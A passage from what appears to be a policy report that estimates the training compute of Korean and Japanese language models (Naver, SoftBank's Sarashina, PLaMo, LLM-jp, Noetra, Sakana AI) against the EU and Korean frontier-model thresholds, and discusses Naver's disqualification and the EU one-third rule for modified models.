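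Naver's competition entry was a SEED model with 32 billion parameters that can interpret images as well as text. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes it, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a smaller model that also handles sound. Training the 32B model would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP with six trillion tokens, the number used for THINK, or 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP with 36 trillion. It would cross the EU threshold at 52 trillion tokens and the Korean one at 521 trillion.

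| Naver model | Input that is known | Input that is assumed | Compute (bounded by assumption) | Error needed to reach 10^25 | Error needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, 2021 | 204 billion parameters | 560 billion tokens | At most 6.9 × 10^23 | 15 times | 146 times |
| HyperCLOVA X, 2023–24 | None | 82 to 204 billion parameters, 2 to 3.5 trillion tokens | 9.8 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 times | 23 times |
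| HyperCLOVA X THINK, 2025 | 6 trillion tokens | 32 to 204 billion parameters | 1.2 to 7.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| SEED 32B Think | 32 billion parameters | 6 to 36 trillion tokens | 1.2 to 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| SEED 8B Omni | 8 billion parameters | 36 trillion tokens | At most 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.8 times | 58 times |

The errors in the table are calculated from the top of each range, so they are the smallest that would change the result. An error of 1.4 times is easy to make, so these bounds alone cannot rule out the EU presumption for THINK or the 32-billion-parameter model. From the bottom of their ranges, reaching the EU threshold would take an error of more than eight times. No plausible error would bring any of the models to the Korean threshold.

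### Why the ministry disqualified Naver

In early January 2026, critics said that the weights of the vision encoder in Naver's entry closely matched those of an encoder from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. A vision encoder is a separate neural network that turns images into numbers the language model can process. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reports that the critics compared the weights, which both companies had published, using two standard measures of similarity.

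Naver acknowledged using the encoder. The company said it chose the encoder to make the whole system efficient, and asked the public to distinguish the encoder from the parts Naver had developed itself.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, while the five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver's benchmark results were good enough to advance, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*, but the ministry ruled that a model using another developer's encoder weights failed its independence requirement. Naver replied that it could replace the encoder, but that it respected the decision and would not try again, although the ministry let the eliminated teams apply for the vacant place.

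Whether Naver had fair warning is disputed. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* quotes earlier guidance in which the ministry defined a domestic model as one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training, rather than fine-tuning a foreign model. That definition clearly excludes a fine-tuned Qwen, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a Korean language model with a Qwen component attached. Kan and colleagues write that the ministry settled the point only after the teams had submitted their models, when it decided that teams could copy a foreign architecture but had to train every component themselves from fresh weights.

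The ministry had a practical reason to be strict. The Asia Business Daily lists licensing among the problems with Naver's entry, and a country that wants a model it can operate without foreign permission has reason to avoid parts licensed from another company. Naver's offer to replace the encoder is a weaker defense than it sounds, because if the encoder was easy to replace, Naver's dependence on it was slight, but Naver could also have replaced it before the evaluation.

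### What makes a model homegrown

The borrowed encoder was enough to disqualify Naver's model as a national one, though it saved Naver very little compute. Vision encoders usually have fewer than a billion parameters. If Alibaba had trained one with a billion parameters on ten trillion image patches, it would have used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 percent of the EU threshold.

LG says it did not train its second entry, K-EXAONE 2.0, from scratch. The model still advanced because it started from LG's own weights. The ministry's test is therefore who trained the weights, and a Korean developer may reuse its own without limit. After the Naver decision, the ministry considered giving the "from scratch" criterion separate standards and points in later rounds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

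The safety duties in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act do not depend on where a model came from, so Naver would be responsible for a system above 10^26 FLOP even if it had not trained every component. Naver's model is homegrown in the sense that a Korean company developed and released it, but it failed the competition's stricter standard. Models that consist mostly of another developer's weights raise a harder question, which comes up with Sakana AI in Japan.

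### How the ministry would learn an undisclosed figure

Korean companies assess their own systems. A company that concludes its system is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold has nothing to report under Article 32, so the ministry may never see the calculation. The ministry can investigate only if it has reason to suspect a breach.

Published weights would show the ministry a model's parameter count and, as Naver found, any resemblance to another model, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. For a closed model, the ministry would have neither the parameter count nor the token count. It could estimate compute from benchmark scores, but given the average error of Epoch AI's method, the true figure behind an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could easily be 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

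The ministry would do better to start with hardware. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips for months, and a company can hardly assemble that many unnoticed. The ministry could rule out every developer with only one or two thousand chips. It could then ask the few that remain for their chip logs and token counts, and use these to estimate their training compute within a small margin.

The ministry already has much of this information for models in the national competition because it pays for the chips. Naver, however, trained on its own hardware in the first round and even rented chips to the government for other teams. Since its disqualification, it has had no reason to show the ministry its competition models. But on 3 September 2026 the ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud, over one led by SK Telecom, to build a foundation model for cybersecurity (The Korea Times, 2026). As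 the funder, the ministry can require the group to disclose its training compute as a condition of support. It has good reason to do so because a model with strong cybersecurity skills is more likely than most to meet the Korean condition about broad and serious harm.

The EU can get the training compute figure more simply, because developers of general-purpose models must include it in their technical documentation. The Commission can request it even if the developer believes its model is far below the threshold. Some open-source models are exempt. A similar duty in South Korea would add almost no work for a company like LG, which already publishes the figure.

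South Korea's fines are small, and the ministry can impose them only after a company ignores an order, so they add little pressure to count carefully. But a large listed company has its reputation to consider, and the ministry is an important customer and funder of most Korean developers.

So far self-assessment has had no practical effect on Naver, because even the highest estimate for its models is a fourteenth of the Korean threshold. That could change as Naver builds larger data centers. Kan and colleagues report that Naver has committed to 200 megawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip needs four kilowatts, including cooling, that would power 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed for the B200, they could reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. Naver will use most of the chips for other work, including serving customers. But once it has them, the ministry will no longer be able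 to rule out a model above the threshold based on the size of Naver's hardware, and will have to ask the company how much compute it used for training.

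## SoftBank and Preferred Networks in Japan

No Japanese developer appears to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. However, SoftBank has had the hardware to do so since mid-2025 and publishes too little about its newest models to rule it out. Its model of about 460 billion parameters is almost certainly a mixture-of-experts model and probably stayed well below the EU threshold, though a dense model of that size would cross it after only 3.6 trillion training tokens. The first Japanese model to cross either threshold may come from Noetra, a state-backed company in which SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks both take part.

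### SoftBank's 460-billion-parameter model

SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, develops the Sarashina series of language models. Sarashina2-70B (August 2024) is a dense model, and labindex, an online index of AI models, reports that SB Intuitions trained it from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens, about half of them Japanese:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2.1 × 10^12 ≈ 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP (calculated)

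In November 2024 SB Intuitions released a much larger model, Sarashina2-8x70B, which it said had 400 billion parameters (SB Intuitions, 2024). The model card, SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2-8x70B*, lists 465 billion. SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* mentions a Sarashina model with 460 billion parameters that the company completed in the financial year ending in March 2025. This is probably the same model or a later version, since the sizes and dates are so close.

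SB Intuitions built the large model by upcycling the small one. It made eight copies of each layer's feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters, and trained them further as experts. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, tags the model "mixtral", after a Mistral design that normally sends each token to two of eight experts.

The active parameter count follows from the two models' sizes. Seven extra copies added 395 billion parameters, so each copy has about 56 billion, and the remaining 14 billion process every token. With two experts in use, the active count is 14 + 2 × 56, or about 126 billion. Each training token therefore took about 7.6 × 10^11 FLOP.

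SB Intuitions does not appear to have published how many tokens it used after upcycling, so the totals below rest on assumed token counts. If it used another 2.1 trillion, the total would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to train the original 70B model. If it used 10 trillion, as many as in the first training phase of its later three-billion-parameter model (SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B*), the total would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Crossing the EU threshold would have taken about 12 trillion tokens after upcycling. The lower total is more plausible, because SB Intuitions released the large model only three months after the 70B one, and developers upcycle a model to avoid a long training run.

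### SoftBank's newer models

SoftBank uses the large model as a "teacher" whose outputs help train smaller models for customers, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini. The EU count excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but includes the compute used to train Sarashina mini and generate its synthetic training text. Training a dense model of this size would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP with 10 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. It would cross the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

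By October 2026 the company had moved on to Sarashina3. 林 (2026) reports in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも* that SB Intuitions opened six of these models to the public in a free trial, including a general model called Sarashina3 mini and a translation model. Their sizes and token counts do not seem to be public. SB Intuitions says its tokenizer needs half as many tokens for a Japanese text as the tokenizers of American models. For a given number of active parameters, that halves the compute needed to train on the text.

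The hardware leaves room for a larger run. In July 2025 SoftBank completed a system with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025). At the speed assumed earlier for the B200, a chip of that generation, the system performs about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day:

4,000 × 9 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

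It would reach the EU threshold in 32 days and the Korean one in 322. At the lower speed that SK Telecom achieved on its B200s, the first run would take 56 days and the second about a year and a half. SoftBank added 1,224 chips on a second platform in December 2025 and planned to expand it to over 4,000 (SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, 2025). A Sarashina3 model above 10^25 FLOP is therefore possible, though SoftBank has announced nothing that suggests one. A model above 10^26 is very unlikely.

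SoftBank also wants to combine several specialised 70-billion-parameter models into one with about a trillion parameters. Under the EU rules, the Commission counts the compute behind all merged weights, so the total would depend heavily on how SoftBank trains the specialists. A trillion-parameter model with Sarashina2-70B's layout would have about 17 experts. If SoftBank trained 17 specialists separately on 2.1 trillion tokens each, the merged model would start at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If it trained one base model and then adapted 17 copies with 100 billion tokens each, the merged model would start at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

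### Preferred Networks' PLaMo models

Preferred Networks published the inputs for its largest early model. Hirokawa, Komatsu and colleagues (2024), in *PLaMo-100B*, describe a dense model with 100 billion parameters, which the company trained from scratch on two trillion tokens:

6 × 100 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated)

PLaMo-100B would have needed nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and 167 trillion to reach the Korean one.

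Preferred Networks then built smaller models. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) compares PLaMo-100B with new eight-billion-parameter models. On pfgen-bench, a test of Japanese text generation, PLaMo 2 8B scored 0.753 and PLaMo-100B scored 0.747. The smaller model also came close to the older one in coding, which the report attributes to better training data. Training an eight-billion-parameter model would take only 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even on 36 trillion tokens.

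Preferred Networks worked with NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, on the PLaMo 3 base models, which have up to 31 billion parameters. The largest would have to be trained on 54 trillion tokens to cross the EU threshold. The company has also released the weights of a translation model, described in its paper *PLaMo 3 Translate*. A model that only translates might not count as general-purpose in the EU.

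### The public LLM-jp models

The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo leads LLM-jp, a public project that builds open Japanese models for research. The institute trained LLM-jp-3 172B (2024), a dense model with 172 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens. That took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated), which is nearly twice as much as PLaMo-100B and the highest total that can be calculated from published inputs.

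Like Preferred Networks, the institute has since moved to smaller models. Its September 2026 series has models of 8.6, 32 and 33.2 billion parameters (春夏冬, 2026, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*). The institute post-trained the series on about 35 billion tokens, three times as many as for the previous series. For the largest model, that comes to 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold.

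| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-70B | 70 billion, dense | 2.1 trillion | 8.8 × 10^23 (calculated) | 9% | 0.9% |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | About 126 of 465 billion active | 2.1 trillion, plus 2.1 to 10 trillion (assumed) | 2.5 to 8.5 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | 25 to 85% | 2.5 to 8.5% |
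| Sarashina mini | 70 billion, dense (assumed) | 10 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 (bounded by assumption) | 42 to 151% | 4 to 15% |
| PLaMo-100B | 100 billion, dense | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 (calculated) | 12% | 1.2% |
| PLaMo 3, largest NICT base model | 31 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | At most 6.7 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | At most 67% | At most 7% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion, dense | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 (calculated) | 22% | 2.2% |
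| LLM-jp-4.1, largest | 33.2 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | At most 7.2 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | At most 72% | At most 7% |

The assumption of 36 trillion tokens is high for Japanese developers. Every Japanese model in the table with a published token count used about two trillion.

### The state-backed trillion-parameter plan

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda founded Noetra in 2026 to build a Japanese foundation model for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Particle News' *Japans tech giants launch physical AI venture to build trillion parameter models* reports that each company holds more than 10 percent, and that the venture aims for a trillion parameters and plans to hire about 100 engineers. Preferred Networks (2026) announced its own investment in June, and its engineers work on the project alongside SoftBank's. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, also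 leads SB Intuitions.

The industry ministry selected the project on 30 June 2026. Noetra shares it with AIST, a national research institute, which is responsible for the more exploratory research. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the project will receive up to one trillion yen over five years. The first year's share is 387.3 billion yen, and later payments depend on progress.

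Noetra plans a data center in a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka. It will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, nearly three times as many as South Korea has planned for its frontier project. Construction is scheduled to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Until the data center opens, Noetra will use computing from providers in Japan.

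Noetra plans to start with a text reasoning model in the fiscal year ending in March 2027. It plans a model that also handles images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released a model.

### What Noetra would need to cross each threshold

Noetra has not said how many of the trillion parameters each token would use, so the amount of compute could vary widely. The table covers four possible numbers of parameters used per token for a model of that size.

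| Design | Active parameters | Tokens to 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sparse as Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
| As sparse as Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Same active count as Sarashina2-8x70B | 126 billion | 13 trillion | 132 trillion |
| Dense | 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |

Hardly any developer would now choose a dense model of this size, because it would be very expensive to run. Pre-training a model with either of the two sparsest designs on about 15 trillion tokens would take between 3 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

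The government's initial ambition is consistent with a total in that range. At a February briefing, NEDO, the agency that pays out the subsidy, presented the ministry's plan to start with a model about as good as the open models Japanese companies already use, then add other kinds of data and deeper reasoning step by step (*公募説明会*, 2026). 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), drawing on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan has chosen to specialise in manufacturing because it finds it increasingly hard to catch up with American and Chinese companies on the most advanced models.

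The supply of chips also limits the first model's training compute. If Noetra had used 4,000 B200s without a break from its public launch on 16 July 2026 to the end of March 2027, they would have performed 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP (bounded by assumption), still under the Korean threshold. Noetra could rent more chips. At the price South Korea's science ministry pays for them, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 210 million dollars, roughly 9 percent of the first year's subsidy. But finding that many available chips in Japan would be difficult, and a model meant to match existing open ones does not need that many.

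From mid-2028, the data center's 27,500 chips could reach the EU threshold in five days and the Korean one in 47 at the speed assumed for the B200. If Rubin chips sustain twice that speed, reaching the Korean threshold would take 23 days. At the slower speed, the data center could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a single model would need 13 percent of that capacity to cross the Korean threshold. This share is between those Denain and Wu estimate for final training runs at OpenAI and MiniMax.

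Training on video could use much of this capacity, because video supplies far more tokens than Japanese text. Training compute would also accumulate across stages if Noetra builds each model from the previous one's weights, as SB Intuitions did with Sarashina2. The model planned for fiscal 2028 is therefore likely to cross the EU threshold if Noetra trains it mainly in Sakai, and a Noetra model above 10^26 FLOP is plausible by 2030. Delays in construction or chip deliveries would push both dates back.

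### If the EU or Korean test applied

No current Japanese model clearly meets the EU or Korean test. Under the EU test, only Sarashina mini and Sarashina3 are in real doubt, and SB Intuitions could settle the question by publishing two numbers. The Commission could still designate a smaller model, but it would have little reason to pick one with few European users. Every model in the table above used too little compute to meet the Korean test.

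Noetra's later models could meet the Korean compute condition but still fall outside Article 32 if they were less advanced than the leading models, which is quite possible for a project that specialises in manufacturing. They would meet the serious-harm condition more easily, because software that controls factory machines, vehicles or robots can injure people directly.

A Japanese developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European one. Sarashina2-70B, PLaMo-100B and LLM-jp-3 172B each took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so they would normally count as general-purpose models there, and uploading weights to a public site can be enough to place a model on the EU market. The basic duties then depend partly on the license. LLM-jp-4.1 is under Apache 2.0, so its developer would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Sarashina2-8x70B has a non-commercial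 license, which does not qualify as open-source under the Commission's guidelines, so its developer, SB Intuitions, would also need technical documentation and an authorised representative in the EU by August 2027.

The extra duties for systemic-risk models would also apply above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Noetra could become subject to these duties without selling anything in Europe itself. If it supplied a model to Honda in Japan, and Honda built the model into a robot for sale in Germany, Noetra would be responsible for the model under the guidelines unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU. In that case, Honda would be responsible.

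Much less would change in South Korea for now. The AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users, so a company offering a Sarashina chatbot there would have to disclose that its answers come from AI. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative.

### Safety conditions in Japanese subsidies

Japan could use subsidies to set safety requirements that its law lacks, but the published descriptions of Noetra's subsidy focus on industrial use. NEDO's project summary commits the project to releasing trained weights within Japan before the five years are over, publishing its research findings, and managing the release to ensure "transparency and public benefit". It doesn't mention compute reports, tests for dangerous capabilities or review by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The detailed grant terms may add such requirements.

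The clearest restriction concerns national security. 快科技 reports that Noetra will open its models to Japanese companies in line with the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which controls exports of sensitive technology. These controls may keep a model away from a foreign rival or military, but they do not require the developer to check what the model can do.

In February 2026, NICT and SB Intuitions began a joint safety research project (NICT, 2026). SB Intuitions works on alignment and filters for its models, and NICT develops ways to detect and suppress inappropriate outputs. The project is a research agreement, and SoftBank's public funding does not appear to depend on its results.

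The ministry could fairly easily make further funding for Noetra conditional on a compute total and an independent safety evaluation. It already reviews progress before releasing more money, and more than 600 billion of the trillion yen has yet to be paid. It could add both requirements to each review without changing the AI law. The change would be most useful before June 2028, when the Sakai data center is due to open.

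## Sakana AI and models built on other developers' weights

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, mostly starts from models that other developers have trained, whereas SoftBank and Preferred Networks trained their main models from scratch. A Sakana model therefore has two compute figures, the original developer's and Sakana's own, and Sakana's is usually far smaller. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. None of Sakana's known models appears to be near that threshold. It is unclear whose compute counts under South Korea's rules.

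In a funding announcement, Sakana AI said it combines existing models instead of "training yet another large foundation model from scratch".

### How evolutionary merging works

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models without further training. The simplest method averages the weights, which requires models descended from the same base so that their parameters correspond. People have often chosen how much of each model to use by intuition. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes using software to search for these proportions instead.

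The Sakana team wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They took one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all of which other developers had made by further training Mistral 7B, a small open model from Mistral. The main version of their method has five steps:

1. Subtract Mistral 7B's weights from those of each descendant. The difference shows what the further training changed.
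2. Delete a random part of each difference and scale up the rest to compensate. Where the differences pull a parameter in opposite directions, keep only the changes that agree with the overall direction.
3. Multiply each difference by a weighting factor and add the results to Mistral 7B's weights. This gives a new model of the same size.
4. Test the new model on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counts only if the number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.
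5. Give the score to an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes new recipes based on the most successful ones so far, and repeat.

Each recipe consists of six numbers, two for each of the three source models. One sets how much of the model's difference to keep, and the other sets its weight. The team ran 1,000 trials and kept the best recipe. On a separate set of 250 problems, the merged model scored 52 percent, while the best of its sources scored 30 percent. Fine-tuning the sources on the same 1,069 problems raised the best score only to 43 percent. The team raised the merged model's score to 55 percent by adding a second technique, which stacks layers from two models.

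The search is cheap because the computer only runs the models forward. If each question and answer took 1,000 tokens, the 1,000 trials would have used:

1,000 × 1,069 × 1,000 × 2 × 7 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP (bounded by assumption)

Adapting Mistral 7B to Japanese had already taken 100 billion tokens and 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP (calculated), 280 times as much compute. Newer methods can make the search use even less compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one alternative to evolution finds similarly good recipes with far fewer trials.

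### Sakana's releases since 2025

TinySwallow-1.5B, from January 2025, is small enough to run on a phone. Sakana made it by distilling a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Alibaba had trained the smaller Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP (calculated).

Namazu is a Japanese-language model for business use. OpenRouter's *Sakana Namazu* (2026) lists its release date as 11 August 2026. Sakana AI built it on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 and tuned it on in-house data. The tuning made the model refuse fewer questions on certain topics. Its score on Sakana's own test of political neutrality rose from 34 to 56 percent.

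Namazu Small followed in November. Sakana AI (2026) started from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The company did the continued pre-training and post-training itself. The model draws on research that the Japanese government supported. Namazu Small would not have qualified for South Korea's competition, since the ministry disqualified Naver for using a foreign component much smaller than a whole language model.

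| Model | Starting weights | Compute behind the starting weights | Sakana's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLLM-JP, 2024 | Three descendants of Mistral 7B | Not published | About 1.5 × 10^19 for the search (bounded by assumption) |
| TinySwallow-1.5B, 2025 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 (calculated) | Not published |
| Namazu, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | About 3.0 × 10^24, if similar to Kimi K2 (bounded by assumption) | Not published |
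| Namazu Small, 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano | At most 6.5 × 10^23, with 36 trillion tokens (bounded by assumption) | Not published |

Fugu, which Sakana launched in June 2026, calls other companies' models instead of merging models or building on a single borrowed one. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model trained to divide a task among these models and combine their answers. In an earlier announcement, Sakana described Fugu itself as a small model. Sakana says the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on demanding benchmarks, although it can use neither of them. The models that Fugu calls run after its training, so their computation does not count towards its training compute.

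### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the company legally responsible for it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

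The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Further training usually uses the same active parameters as the original run, so a third of the compute corresponds to roughly a third of the tokens. If Kimi K2.6 was trained on the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2, Sakana would have had to train it on another 5.2 trillion to become the provider of Namazu. That is about 50 times the text used to adapt Mistral 7B to Japanese.

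If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one of its own thresholds. When the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as only the compute that directly updates the parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore does not count towards a modifier's one-third limit, although it does count towards the 10^25 threshold.

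### Two examples

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold, so the same rule has different consequences for companies that modify them.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (disclosed) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated) |
| Modifier becomes provider above | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.9 trillion tokens |
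| Limit if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 150 billion tokens |
| Modified model's category | Systemic risk | Ordinary general-purpose, unless the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP |

A company that used more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama would become the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the modified model inherits the presumption from the original. The company would have to notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties. Few modifiers will do that much training. The programmer Simon Willison describes Shisa V2 405B, a Japanese model built on Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers present it as a step towards "homegrown AI". Training it on an assumed ten billion tokens would have taken 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the original.

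The one-third limit for Llama is higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer that used the same amount of compute to modify Llama would not even count as a provider under the one-third test.

For DeepSeek-V3, the modifier's duties depend on how much compute it adds. If it adds between 1.1 and 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, and its duties cover only the modification. Its training summary, for example, would describe the new data and not DeepSeek's. If it adds more than 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what DeepSeek used, the total including DeepSeek's compute passes 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

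Japanese research groups also use smaller foreign base models. Swallow LLM (2026) describes models made by further training Qwen3 models, including the one with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B). Training Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated), so a developer modifying it would need to use another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to become the provider. Even then, the total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the EU threshold.

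### Where the one-third rule leaves a gap

A modified model can pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly becoming responsible for it as a systemic-risk model. Suppose the original was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company added 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier is not the provider under the indicative test because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. This can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 3, whose weights anyone can download and modify, may be in that range.

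Merging creates a similar uncertainty. The guidelines add up the compute behind all the merged weights, but they do not specify which parent model is the "original model" for the one-third test, or whether a base shared by several parents counts once or several times. Counting it once seems more sensible, since its developer trained it only once.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so in such cases the Commission could still treat a modifier as the provider if the change in capabilities or risk were significant enough. It currently expects few modifications to meet the test and says it may change its approach as companies use more compute to modify models.

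### Derived models in South Korea

The cumulative compute in South Korea's Article 32 seems, from the wording, to include the compute used to train inherited weights. If it does, a Korean company that lightly fine-tuned a model above 10^26 FLOP would meet the compute condition. None of the decree's three conditions covers when responsibility passes from the original developer to a modifier, and neither the act nor the decree appears to contain an equivalent of the one-third rule. The duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and companies that use others' AI in their products, so the original developer and the modifier could both be responsible.

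If the ministry counted only the compute used to modify a model, Article 32 would almost never apply to a derived model. A company would have to use 10^26 FLOP for the modification alone, more than twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The choice between these readings has had little practical effect so far, because none of the open models discussed here reaches 10^26 FLOP. Sakana may still have to disclose AI-generated content in South Korea, where it released a mobile chat app on 2 December 2026.

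### Whether foreign weights are a way around frontier duties

A company that starts from foreign weights can offer a much more capable product than would be expected from its own compute. Namazu Small scored 73.5 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, while Nvidia's finished version of the same base model scored 29.3 percent. The two did about equally badly on tests of recalling facts without a search. Sakana has not said how much compute the improvement took, but a modifier can change what a model does without using close to a third of the original training compute.

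Starting from foreign weights makes a legal difference mainly when the original model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B was. Kimi K2.6 is probably below that threshold, so Sakana would not have faced the presumption even if it had trained the same model from scratch.

In that case, the original developer already has the frontier duties, which weakens the objection. Meta must assess and reduce the risks of Llama whether or not a Japanese company adapts it. The Commission shifts duties to companies that make large modifications on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. This implies that it expects the original developer to anticipate smaller ones.

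That is a lot to expect when anyone can download the weights. Sakana reduced Namazu's refusals for ordinary commercial reasons, but someone else could use similar training to remove a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The original developer can test for this before release but cannot recall copies afterwards. Meta also has until August 2027 to bring a model as old as Llama 3.1 into compliance.

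If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its base model in the EU, a European company that builds a product on it becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, however little it changes the weights. If the base is a systemic-risk model, the full set of duties applies.

Fugu is harder to fit into these rules. Sakana reports that Fugu-Cyber, a version for security work, scored 86.9 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, which it considers comparable to leading cybersecurity models. The providers of the models that Fugu calls are not responsible for evaluating the combination. If Sakana offered Fugu in the EU, the Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities, autonomy and access to tools. Sakana's chat app is currently not available in the EU, and its credits for start-ups exclude companies that operate there, which Sakana attributes to EU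 data protection law.

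## Whether frontier rules mostly target foreign developers

Frontier rules in the EU and South Korea fall mostly on foreign developers, because American companies have trained nearly all the models above either compute threshold. Both thresholds apply regardless of nationality, and there is little sign that lawmakers chose them to burden foreigners. South Korea also has a separate duty to appoint a local representative, which applies only to companies without an office in the country.

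### What the laws say about nationality

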